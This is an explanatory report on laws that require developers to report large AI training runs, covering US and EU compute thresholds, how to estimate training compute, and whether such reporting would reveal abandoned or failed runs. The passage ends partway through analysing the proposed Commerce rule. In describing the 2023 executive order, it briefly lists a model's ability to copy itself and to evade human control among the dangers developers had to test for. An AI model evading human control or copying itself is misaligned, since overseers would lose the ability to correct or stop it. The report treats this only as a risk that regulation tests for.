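# Mandatory reporting of large AI training runs, and whether it would reveal the ones that fail

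## Why failed training runs go unreported, and what a reporting duty could change

A reporting duty for AI training runs legally requires developers to tell a government when they are training, or are about to train, a very large model. The United States introduced one in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced it. In the European Union, duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of rules based on computing power, puts the threshold for additional EU obligations at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Three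 American states have also legislated. California's governor signed a law on 29 September 2025, New York's signed one that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. In mid-September 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported that the United States still had no broad requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities.

Developers announce successful training runs but seldom mention those they stopped or those that produced weak models. Mandatory reporting laws grew out of worry about models that are too capable, but a duty to report before release could, in principle, also put these failed runs on record.

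### What a training run is, and how one fails

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model on a set of computers, ending when it is completed or abandoned. The computers process a vast amount of text and other data, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it predicts that data better. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the total for a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) at around 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, it would take about 400 million years.

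Companies complete large training runs in months by using many chips at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates such figures from public evidence, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, its estimate is 246 million chip-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The Grok 4 figures are very uncertain because they rest mainly on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Still, such a run clearly costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer can lose much of that before anyone outside the company notices that the run has begun.

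A developer may stop a training run early because the model has stopped improving or because the chips have become more valuable elsewhere. If the developer carries nothing of the model forward, the run counts as abandoned. A run that crashes because of a hardware fault and resumes from the last saved copy of the weights is still the same run.

A run may also go to completion but produce a model less capable than its developer had planned. Such a missed target is harder to identify than an abandoned run because the target is usually a private forecast. The developer can even release the model under a more modest name, leaving outsiders unable to tell that the run fell short.

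Other runs finish, but the developer does not release the resulting model. Instead, it uses the model to build another one, perhaps by starting a new run from its weights or by having it generate training data for a smaller model. Whether such a run failed depends on what the developer originally intended, since some companies train large models specifically for this purpose.

It is hard to say how many failed runs go unreported, but there could be many. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on all their research computing with what they spent on the final runs behind released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024, 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and training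 models that the companies never released.

Denain and Wu's figures show that outsiders see only a minority of the spending. They do not imply a failure rate of 80 or 90%, because many experiments are small and nobody meant to keep the resulting models. The figures also measure money rather than operations, and they cover only three companies, with wide error bars on each. They became public only because somebody had to inform investors. MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and OpenAI's came from investor documents that journalists had seen. All of these are totals for a period, so a large run could fail within a $5 billion total and a reader of the accounts would be unable to tell.

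### Why developers keep quiet

Selective disclosure means announcing successes but not failures, which gives outsiders a biased sample. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how lopsided disclosure is even for successful models. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company had published a particular fact about its flagship model or its own practices. Twelve published evaluations of the model's capabilities. Two, IBM and the business-software company Writer, published the amount of compute (the total number of operations) used to build it, including experiments. None of the indicators covers abandoned runs.

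Competition is the best-documented motive for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies which have invested heavily in computing may see it as a core advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it. Companies have, if anything, more reason to hide a failed run than a successful one, because a rival that hears that a method breaks down at scale can avoid the expense of finding out for itself. Denain and Wu discuss a version of this argument for successes, in which companies behind the frontier learn from the leaders what works and so need fewer experiments. Their data support it weakly (MiniMax fits the pattern, Z.ai doesn't), but the same reasoning applies to knowledge of what fails.

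Investors give developers another reason not to report failed runs. Wan and colleagues point out that good evaluation results help to sell a model, and that investors rely on them to judge which models are useful. A company that raises money on the promise that more compute produces better models has little reason to volunteer an expensive counterexample. This last point is an inference. Wan and colleagues document the marketing value of good results, but nobody has caught a company hiding a bad one for this reason. American securities rules do force some disclosure. CNA notes that public companies must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, but that rule does not cover a weak model.

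Labs probably also keep failed runs private to avoid losing staff. Researchers like to work where the best models are, so a public failure would help rivals recruit them. The evidence for this motive is thin.

A company can disclose its training costs despite these pressures. IBM earned full marks for compute in the index, and reported that its small model Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run (the main, longest stage of training). But IBM is an outlier, and the companies with the largest runs disclose the least. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the university's annual survey of AI, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

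### What outsiders get wrong

Suppose four developers each attempt a training run ten times larger than any before it. Three of the runs stall, and their developers don't report them. The fourth produces a strong model, which its developer announces. An outsider concludes that a tenfold increase in scale works, when it worked once in four attempts, at perhaps four times the apparent cost.

Existing counts of large models leave out training runs that were never announced, including failed ones. Epoch AI counts the models above a given level of compute and projects the count forward. The first above 10^26 FLOP in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and on current trends there would be around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The dataset is useful for counting publicly announced models, but it gives only a lower bound on the number of attempted runs.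 Nobody outside the companies can say how much higher the true number is.

Even a correct estimate of a successful run's compute can wrongly suggest that a developer is scaling back. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a final run that was smaller than the previous flagship's. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted.

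Unreported runs include some successes as well as failures. A developer that finishes a powerful model and keeps it for its own engineers, or uses it to train a smaller successor, looks slower from outside than it is. Readers of announcements therefore cannot correct for the bias by lowering every estimate of progress by a fixed amount.

Governments have reason to care about such errors. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that policymakers need a view of where AI capabilities are heading, much as climate policy needs scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also cite the Cold War "missile gap," when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure to build more American ones. Better information would ease such fears in many cases, though they concede that in some it could speed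 up a race.

### When a duty begins

Whether a law covers a failed run depends first on its trigger, the event that creates the duty to report. The duty could begin when the developer plans a run, starts it, crosses a compute threshold during it, or releases the resulting model. The table shows which failures a regulator would learn of under each trigger, for a run that its developer expects to pass the threshold.

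| Trigger | Stopped before reaching the threshold | Stopped after passing the threshold | Finished above the threshold, model never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reported, as a plan | Reported, as a plan | Reported, as a plan |
| Start | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Crossing the threshold | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Release | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

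The plan trigger gives the earliest warning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something similar, with companies notifying the government before a frontier run. The paper predicts a light burden, since only a few companies could manage such a run and each would do so once or twice a year. Epoch AI's projection suggests a heavier burden by 2030 unless the threshold rises, and the proposal does intend to raise it. The weakness of this trigger is that a regulator that receives notice of a planned run and hears nothing more cannot tell whether the developer never began it, abandoned it on day 50, or is still training.

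Starting a run is a more definite event, and a notice filed then confirms that the run took place. Crossing a threshold is more definite still, because it depends on operations already performed rather than on a forecast. For the same reason, a duty triggered by the threshold misses any run that collapses before reaching it.

Release is the worst trigger for reporting failed runs, however carefully the rule is drafted, because a duty that begins when a developer offers a model to others never applies to a model that is never offered. Kwon and Casper make the same point about models that companies use only internally. A regulator can learn about a released model without the company's help, through user reports, press coverage and outside research. A model kept inside the company produces no such signals, and a power to demand documents is of little use to an official who doesn't know there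 is anything to ask about. Abandoned runs are even harder to detect than the internal models Kwon and Casper discuss, since a model in internal use may at least cause an accident or alarm an employee, while one shut down partway through training does neither.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led project, includes another possible trigger: a report whenever a model shows one of a listed set of capabilities. This would catch models that turned out stronger than expected, but rarely those that disappointed.

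Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper note. Because the protocol arrives first, a missing result is easy to spot. A notice filed at the start of a training run could work the same way if someone is later required to report the result. The reporting trigger only determines whether the regulator learns of a run, so reporting the outcome needs a separate obligation.

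### Who learns what

The regulator and the public are different audiences, and a filing that reaches the first may never reach the second. The existence of a run and its outcome are different facts too. Crossing them gives four questions to put to any law:

- Does the regulator learn that the run existed?
- Does the regulator learn how it ended?
- Does the public learn that the run existed?
- Does the public learn how it ended?

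A regulator that knows only that a training run took place can count attempts and contact the company. If it also knows the outcome, it can calculate what share of large runs fail and whether that share is rising. The public needs both facts to correct its view of AI progress, but it lacks the regulator's access to companies and learns only what the law or the developer makes public. Outcomes are harder to judge when a model misses its target. If the model is released, everyone learns that the run existed, but even the regulator can't tell that it fell short unless the developer stated the target beforehand.

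There is a serious argument for keeping reports with the regulator rather than publishing them. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on large runs would be commercially and strategically sensitive, that a government office holding all of them would be a prime target for spies, and that even an official who left for a competing company could take valuable knowledge with them. The risk depends on what the reports contain. A rival would learn fairly little from knowing that a run took place, but might gain a great deal from knowing why it failed. A filing could state that a run ended without giving the reason.

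A "yes" to any of the four questions means that the law requires the developer to provide the information, but the authorities might not notice if the developer withheld it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed the training runs they should, so every "yes" assumes that the developer files honestly.

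## Working out whether a run crosses a reporting threshold

An honest developer still has to work out whether its run is large enough to report. The laws set their thresholds in operations, and data centres have no direct readout of that number. The developer has to estimate it, often before the run begins, from the chips it has reserved and the time it expects to need.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a developer starts a run on 1 March with 50,000 chips and plans to train for 120 days. The model falls behind the developer's internal target, and the developer stops the run on day 50 and reuses nothing from it.

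### The estimate, step by step

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the usual formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, and H is the peak number of operations one chip can perform each second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve.

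Suppose each chip in the example run peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second and the developer expects 35% utilisation. At full speed the 50,000 chips would perform 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and at 35% they perform 1.75 × 10^19. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run uses about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Multiplying that by the number of days the run lasts gives its total compute.

| Day | Date | Compute so far (FLOP) | What happens |
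|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | 0 at the start | Training begins |
| 7 | 7 March | 1.1 × 10^25 | The run passes 10^25 |
| 50 | 19 April | 7.6 × 10^25 | The developer abandons the run |
| 67 | 6 May | 1.0 × 10^26 | The run would have passed 10^26 |
| 120 | 28 June | 1.8 × 10^26 | The run would have finished |

The peak of 10^15 FLOP per second is a round number close to the rating of Nvidia's H100 chip. In one worked example, the European Commission rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation. It calculates that a small language model needing 370,000 hours on the chip used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

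Utilisation is the least certain term in the formula. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so they fall well short of the peak on the manufacturer's data sheet. If the chips in the example had averaged the Commission's 50% instead of 35%, the run would have stood at 1.1 × 10^26 when the developer stopped it, above the American threshold instead of below it. It would have reached the threshold at about 46%. The figure that monitoring software labels "GPU utilisation" can be misleading, because it is often the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all. That share can be near 100% while the chip performs a third of the operations it could. A developer that put 90% into the formula on this basis would overstate the example run by a factor of about two and a half.

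The peak rate depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit ones. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally whatever its precision, so a run in the 8-bit format can register twice the compute for the same chip-hours. An outsider who guesses the wrong format is therefore off by a factor of two. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal essay on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. The estimate assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit rate, the same chips, time and utilisation give roughly 6 × 10^26.

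Time and counting conventions cause smaller errors. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer should apply the formula to each period separately and add up the results. If the developer measured utilisation only while the chips were working, L must leave out the time when the cluster was down. Most of the work in training is multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and counting that step as one operation instead of two halves the total. The US Department of Commerce counts it as two in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024).

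A developer can check the total it calculated from its chips by also estimating compute from the model and its training data. For many language models, compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. If the example model has a trillion parameters, 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 12.6 trillion tokens, and the developer's logs should show a similar number. The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

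The Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. With a 30% margin of error, the example run would have used between 5.3 × 10^25 and 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP by day 50, so even the upper figure is just under 10^26. The Department of Commerce proposed no margin of error.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that no standard method exists for calculating training compute, and argue that the exact details are not critical while the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems fair for a regulator who wants a rough sorting of models, but it is less help to a developer who estimates 9 × 10^25 operations and has to decide whether to file.

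### Planned compute or actual compute

The example run was planned at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP but used 7.6 × 10^25. It crosses a 10^26 reporting threshold if the law counts planned compute, but not if the law counts only operations performed.

The Department of Commerce chose plans. Its proposed rule covered any company that conducts a training run above 10^26 operations or plans to do so within six months. The developer would have had to tell the department about the example run, although the run stopped 24% short of the threshold. (The department also proposed a threshold for computing clusters, of 10^20 operations per second. That is a speed and not a total, and the example cluster, which peaks at 5 × 10^19, reaches only half of it.)

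The choice makes no difference to this run at the European threshold of 10^25. The planned total is eighteen times that, and the run passes the threshold within a week. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run starts, reasoning that reserving tens of thousands of chips takes planning. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute in case the run grows. Whether the duty to notify applies to a model that never reaches the European market is a separate legal question.

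A planned total is uncertain because the run may not be completed. The Commission asks whether a developer can reasonably foresee that the run is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A developer that abandons half its large runs early might honestly doubt that any one of them will get there. This hardly matters at 10^25, because a run on the scale of the example reaches that threshold before anyone has had time to judge the model. If the same wording applied at 10^26, the duty to report would be weakest for the runs most likely to fail.

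### What counts towards each figure

The state laws use the same threshold as the 2023 executive order, 10^26. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. A third figure, 10^23, is used in two unrelated ways. The executive order set it as a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The European Commission treats a model above 10^23 as general-purpose, and so within the scope of the Act, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is only an indication, because a model trained only for transcription with 10^24 FLOP would meet it but still fall outside the Act, since it can do only one narrow job.

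Developers count compute differently for the two European figures. Below the systemic-risk level, they count only the compute that directly updates the model's weights. For the 10^25 figure, they count the cumulative total, including anything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table compares that total with the Department of Commerce's proposal, which defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power.

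| Compute spent on | EU guidelines, towards 10^25 | US proposed rule of 2024, towards 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments whose results the developer discards | Does not count | Each is a run of its own, reportable only above 10^26 |
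| Evaluations and safety tests | Does not count | Not mentioned, and the model learns nothing from them |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | A run of its own |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Does not count | A run of its own |

Some of the American entries are interpretations of a broad definition, since the department gave only pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. The department's text also has no instruction about adding stages together. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), the total is above 10^26 but neither stage is. The Commission adds the stages together, because it treats everything the developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. California's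 law also counts later retraining towards the total, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models.

The total also depends on how developers count synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. The Commission counts the operations that generated the data, including discarded samples, but not the operations that trained the larger model. A developer could therefore train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, never sell it, use it to teach a model a tenth of the size, and correctly report the small one at little more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The large run would appear in the records only if it needed its own notification.

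The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons people learned from it. The abandoned run in the example seems to fit that description, so if the developer starts again with fresh weights, the new model's count begins at zero. If it starts again from the day-50 weights, all 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the abandoned run count toward the new total. A reported total therefore doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

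A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The cluster in the example would perform that much computation in a little over two days.

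### How many models and companies cross the thresholds

The best public list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Epoch AI compiled it by searching recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads. The list stops in mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum. Another 22 models might belong on it. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative. Grok 4 came later and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 summary.

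Epoch AI rates only nine of these 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tests it on models whose compute it knows. An error of that size can move a model across a threshold. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold. But Epoch AI's separate estimates of the chips and days used to train it, at 35% utilisation and the 16-bit rate, give between 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26. The public evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold.

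Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. By 2030 the projections range from 61 models, if disappointing progress makes investment level off, to 528, if the largest computing cluster costs a trillion dollars. Epoch AI counts a model and its later refinements once, so the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built from V3, are one entry. A law that required a filing for each version would produce more filings than the projection implies.

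Counts of companies are rarer. In 2024 the Department of Commerce thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, which shows how little it knew before companies reported. The European threshold of 10^23 covers more companies, and at least 324 models had probably passed it by May 2025. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, as every provider of a general-purpose model must. That count leaves out companies that had published one, and it doesn't show how many of the companies contacted had trained a model above 10^25.

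### Whether compute still sorts models well

Heim and Koessler make the main case for compute thresholds. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities make more harm possible if people misuse the model or it behaves badly. Each of these relationships is approximate, and they call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They argue that compute works as a first filter, which can pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards a developer needs.

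Most alternatives to a compute threshold come too late to serve as that filter. Capability tests need an existing model, and user counts need a released one. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, with little effort. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so the burden of reporting falls on companies that can afford it. Developers can deliberately stay under the threshold, but using less compute generally gives them a weaker model.

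The researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that any threshold could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for, though they accept that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. Their reply is a better defense of compute thresholds in general than of the specific number in any statute. GPT-5 has since made the problem of obsolete thresholds more concrete.

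Epoch AI says GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because developers changed how they train models. Until around September 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the refinement that follows. Then they found ways to train models to reason step by step, and adding compute to post-training began to improve models as effectively as adding it to pre-training. Epoch AI suggests, as a rough illustration, that $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken time and experiments that it couldn't spare. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to start rising again with GPT-6.

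GPT-4.5 raises another problem for the proxy. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at the model OpenAI meant to call GPT-5. If so, OpenAI missed its target and released the model under a more modest name, but a regulator judging by compute would have considered it one of the most important models in the world.

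The rise of post-training also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also note that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that developers repeat fine-tuning too often to keep measuring it. The 1% figure is now out of date. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI doesn't expect such growth to last much beyond a year, but that is long enough for post-training to catch up. The Commission's choice to count everything therefore looks better now than it did in 2024, despite the extra work.

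Compute is a weak measure of capability, but that matters less for recording failed runs. Compute measures what a developer put into a run, so a run that produces a poor model counts as much as one that produces a good model. A threshold based on capability would exclude disappointing runs by design. The greater danger is that ambitious runs fall below the threshold, either because developers get more from less compute or because legislators raise the threshold to keep the number of reports manageable. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a threshold in both directions, and Epoch AI's projections add to the pressure to raise it. If the threshold were 10^27, the developer would not have to report the example run even at the planning stage.

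## Reporting a run to the US government under the 2023 executive order

The federal duty to report training runs lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made reporting routine. The duty is still the closest the United States has come to a national reporting requirement that begins when a developer plans a run. The department published its full proposal, so readers can work out what officials would have learned about a failed run.

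### What the order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters. A developer came under the duty if it was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one. Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. (A separate part of the order dealt with cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models.)

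Developers had to keep the government informed of "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training such models, and of how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, how they protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to include any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

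Because the order covered planned activities, a developer that had decided on a run had to report it before training began, even if it never released the model. But an abandoned run is neither ongoing nor planned, so once a developer had stopped, it had little more to report about that run under the order's wording, except perhaps who held the leftover weights.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also depends partly on what the model can do, which a developer cannot know before training. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model that performs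 worse than expected may not be able to do any of these things, and so may fall outside the definition.

The order dealt with the uncertainty by covering "potential" models and by setting a compute threshold. Until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The developer in the example planned a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and stopped it at 7.6 × 10^25. It had clearly demonstrated an intent to build a model above the threshold, but the interim threshold was worded in the past tense and no such model ever existed, so a lawyer could have argued either way about whether the run was covered.

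### Whether the Defense Production Act reaches so far

A federal department generally needs authority from Congress before it can require private companies to report to it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the President broad powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony in order to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

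Commerce gave its reasons in the Federal Register when it proposed the permanent rule. The Act defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, and the department expected dual-use foundation models to become important to the same industries. It therefore wanted to know how many companies were developing these models, to decide whether the government needed to stimulate more development. It also wanted evidence that the models were reliable and secure, because an unpredictable model in a weapons system could kill people.

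This reasoning would have justified asking about failures too. If the government wants to know whether industry can supply a certain kind of model, a company's repeated failure to build one is relevant, and arguably more urgent to know about than another success.

Several prominent Republican officials called the order's use of the Act unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that an emergency statute should not serve non-emergency purposes with no direct link to defense production. President George H.W. Bush had raised a similar objection when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992. He said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on Americans who own and work in the nation's businesses.

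Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, defends the rule's legality. He accepts that Commerce was using section 705 in a new way, because it wanted reports indefinitely, while earlier governments had used the section mainly for single studies of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. But he argues that nothing in the Act forbids a continuing survey, and that presidents of both parties have used its powers for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

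Bullock seems right that the text favoured the government. His critics have a better case on policy, since Congress wrote the power for defense production, and an open-ended inquiry into the safety of commercial software is an odd use of it. The order did not last long enough for a court to settle the matter.

The companies were also unlikely to sue. The AI developers that commented on the proposed rule accepted mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, with more time to answer questions and better protection for sensitive information. OpenAI wanted the department to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Depending on how officials interpreted "standardized", that limit could have made it harder for them to ask a developer about a particular run that had gone wrong.

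### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's client note, reports remarks by Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford. She said the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make technology companies tell the government about models that used a lot of computing power. The companies would also have to describe their safety tests.

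That same month, the White House announced that Commerce had begun to require reports on the most powerful models and computing clusters. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024), concluded that the announcement referred to this survey, which the department described publicly eight months later in its proposed rule.

Little is known about the answers. In the proposed rule, Commerce said that companies that had already submitted complete information need not submit it again, so at least some had probably replied, but it did not name them or say how many there were. The first publicly known model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out more than a year after the survey, so the answers were probably more about plans and computing clusters than finished models. If any of those plans led to a run that failed, the developer's answer may be the only federal record that it had intended the run.

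### The rule that Commerce proposed

The department published its proposal on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Companies would have reported on a fixed schedule instead of answering a single survey. The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report training runs and computing clusters above the department's thresholds, whether under way or planned within six months.

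The process had five steps:

1. **Quarterly notice.** The developer emails the department on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing the runs and clusters it plans over the next six months. A notice due on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October.
2. **Questions.** The department replies with questions, and the developer has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. **Corrections.** If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 calendar days to resubmit after the department tells it so. The department can repeat this until the filing is complete.
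4. **Clarification.** The developer has seven calendar days to answer follow-up questions about its earlier answers, and can ask for more time.
5. **Affirmations.** A developer with nothing left to report confirms this every quarter. After seven consecutive confirmations it can stop until it has something new to report.

The questions had to cover the same subjects as the executive order, from training plans to red-team results, along with any other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The department could also ask about anything else, because under the rule the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Bullock points out that this would have given the department very broad power to gather information. He also notes that, unlike companies' voluntary safety promises, the rule would have carried civil and criminal penalties.

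Section 705 would have kept the filings confidential. It forbids the government to publish or disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how to collect and store it.

Commerce expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, which it estimated would number between zero and 15. With 15 companies, that would have been about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work, which costs very little compared with a large run. The range is surprisingly wide, since the department had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. Officials may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers.

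### The example run, notice by notice

The table shows what the developer in the example would have filed if the rule had been in force when it planned its run, assuming it had no other reportable runs or clusters.

| Date | State of the run | What the developer files | What the department can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Planned for 1 March to 28 June | A notice listing the run | A run above 10^26 FLOP is coming |
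| 14 February at the earliest | Not yet started | Answers to the department's questions | How the developer plans to train and protect the model |
| 15 April | Day 46, at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP | A notice listing the run as under way | The run is going ahead |
| 19 April | Abandoned on day 50 | Nothing | The run is still going ahead |
| 15 July | Over for 87 days | An affirmation that it has no applicable activities | The run is no longer on the list |

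Training was due to begin on 1 March, so the developer might already have listed the run in its notice the previous October, which would have covered plans up to 15 April. The department could then have known about the run more than four months before it started, far earlier than any outsider would.

The April notice is accurate when the developer sends it but out of date four days later, when the developer abandons the run. After receiving the notice, the department would send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The department might learn about the abandonment, depending on when the developer replied, because the developer could honestly describe the run as ongoing on 17 April but not after 19 April. The 14-day correction procedure would not help, because it applies to filings that are incomplete when sent, and this one was complete.

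Whether the July filing reveals anything depends on how an inconsistency in the proposal is resolved. The text of the regulation told developers to identify activities planned for the next six months, but the department's explanation also mentioned activities that had occurred during the quarter. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a note from the law firm Skadden by Egan, Simon and colleagues, interprets the rule as covering the past quarter and the next two.

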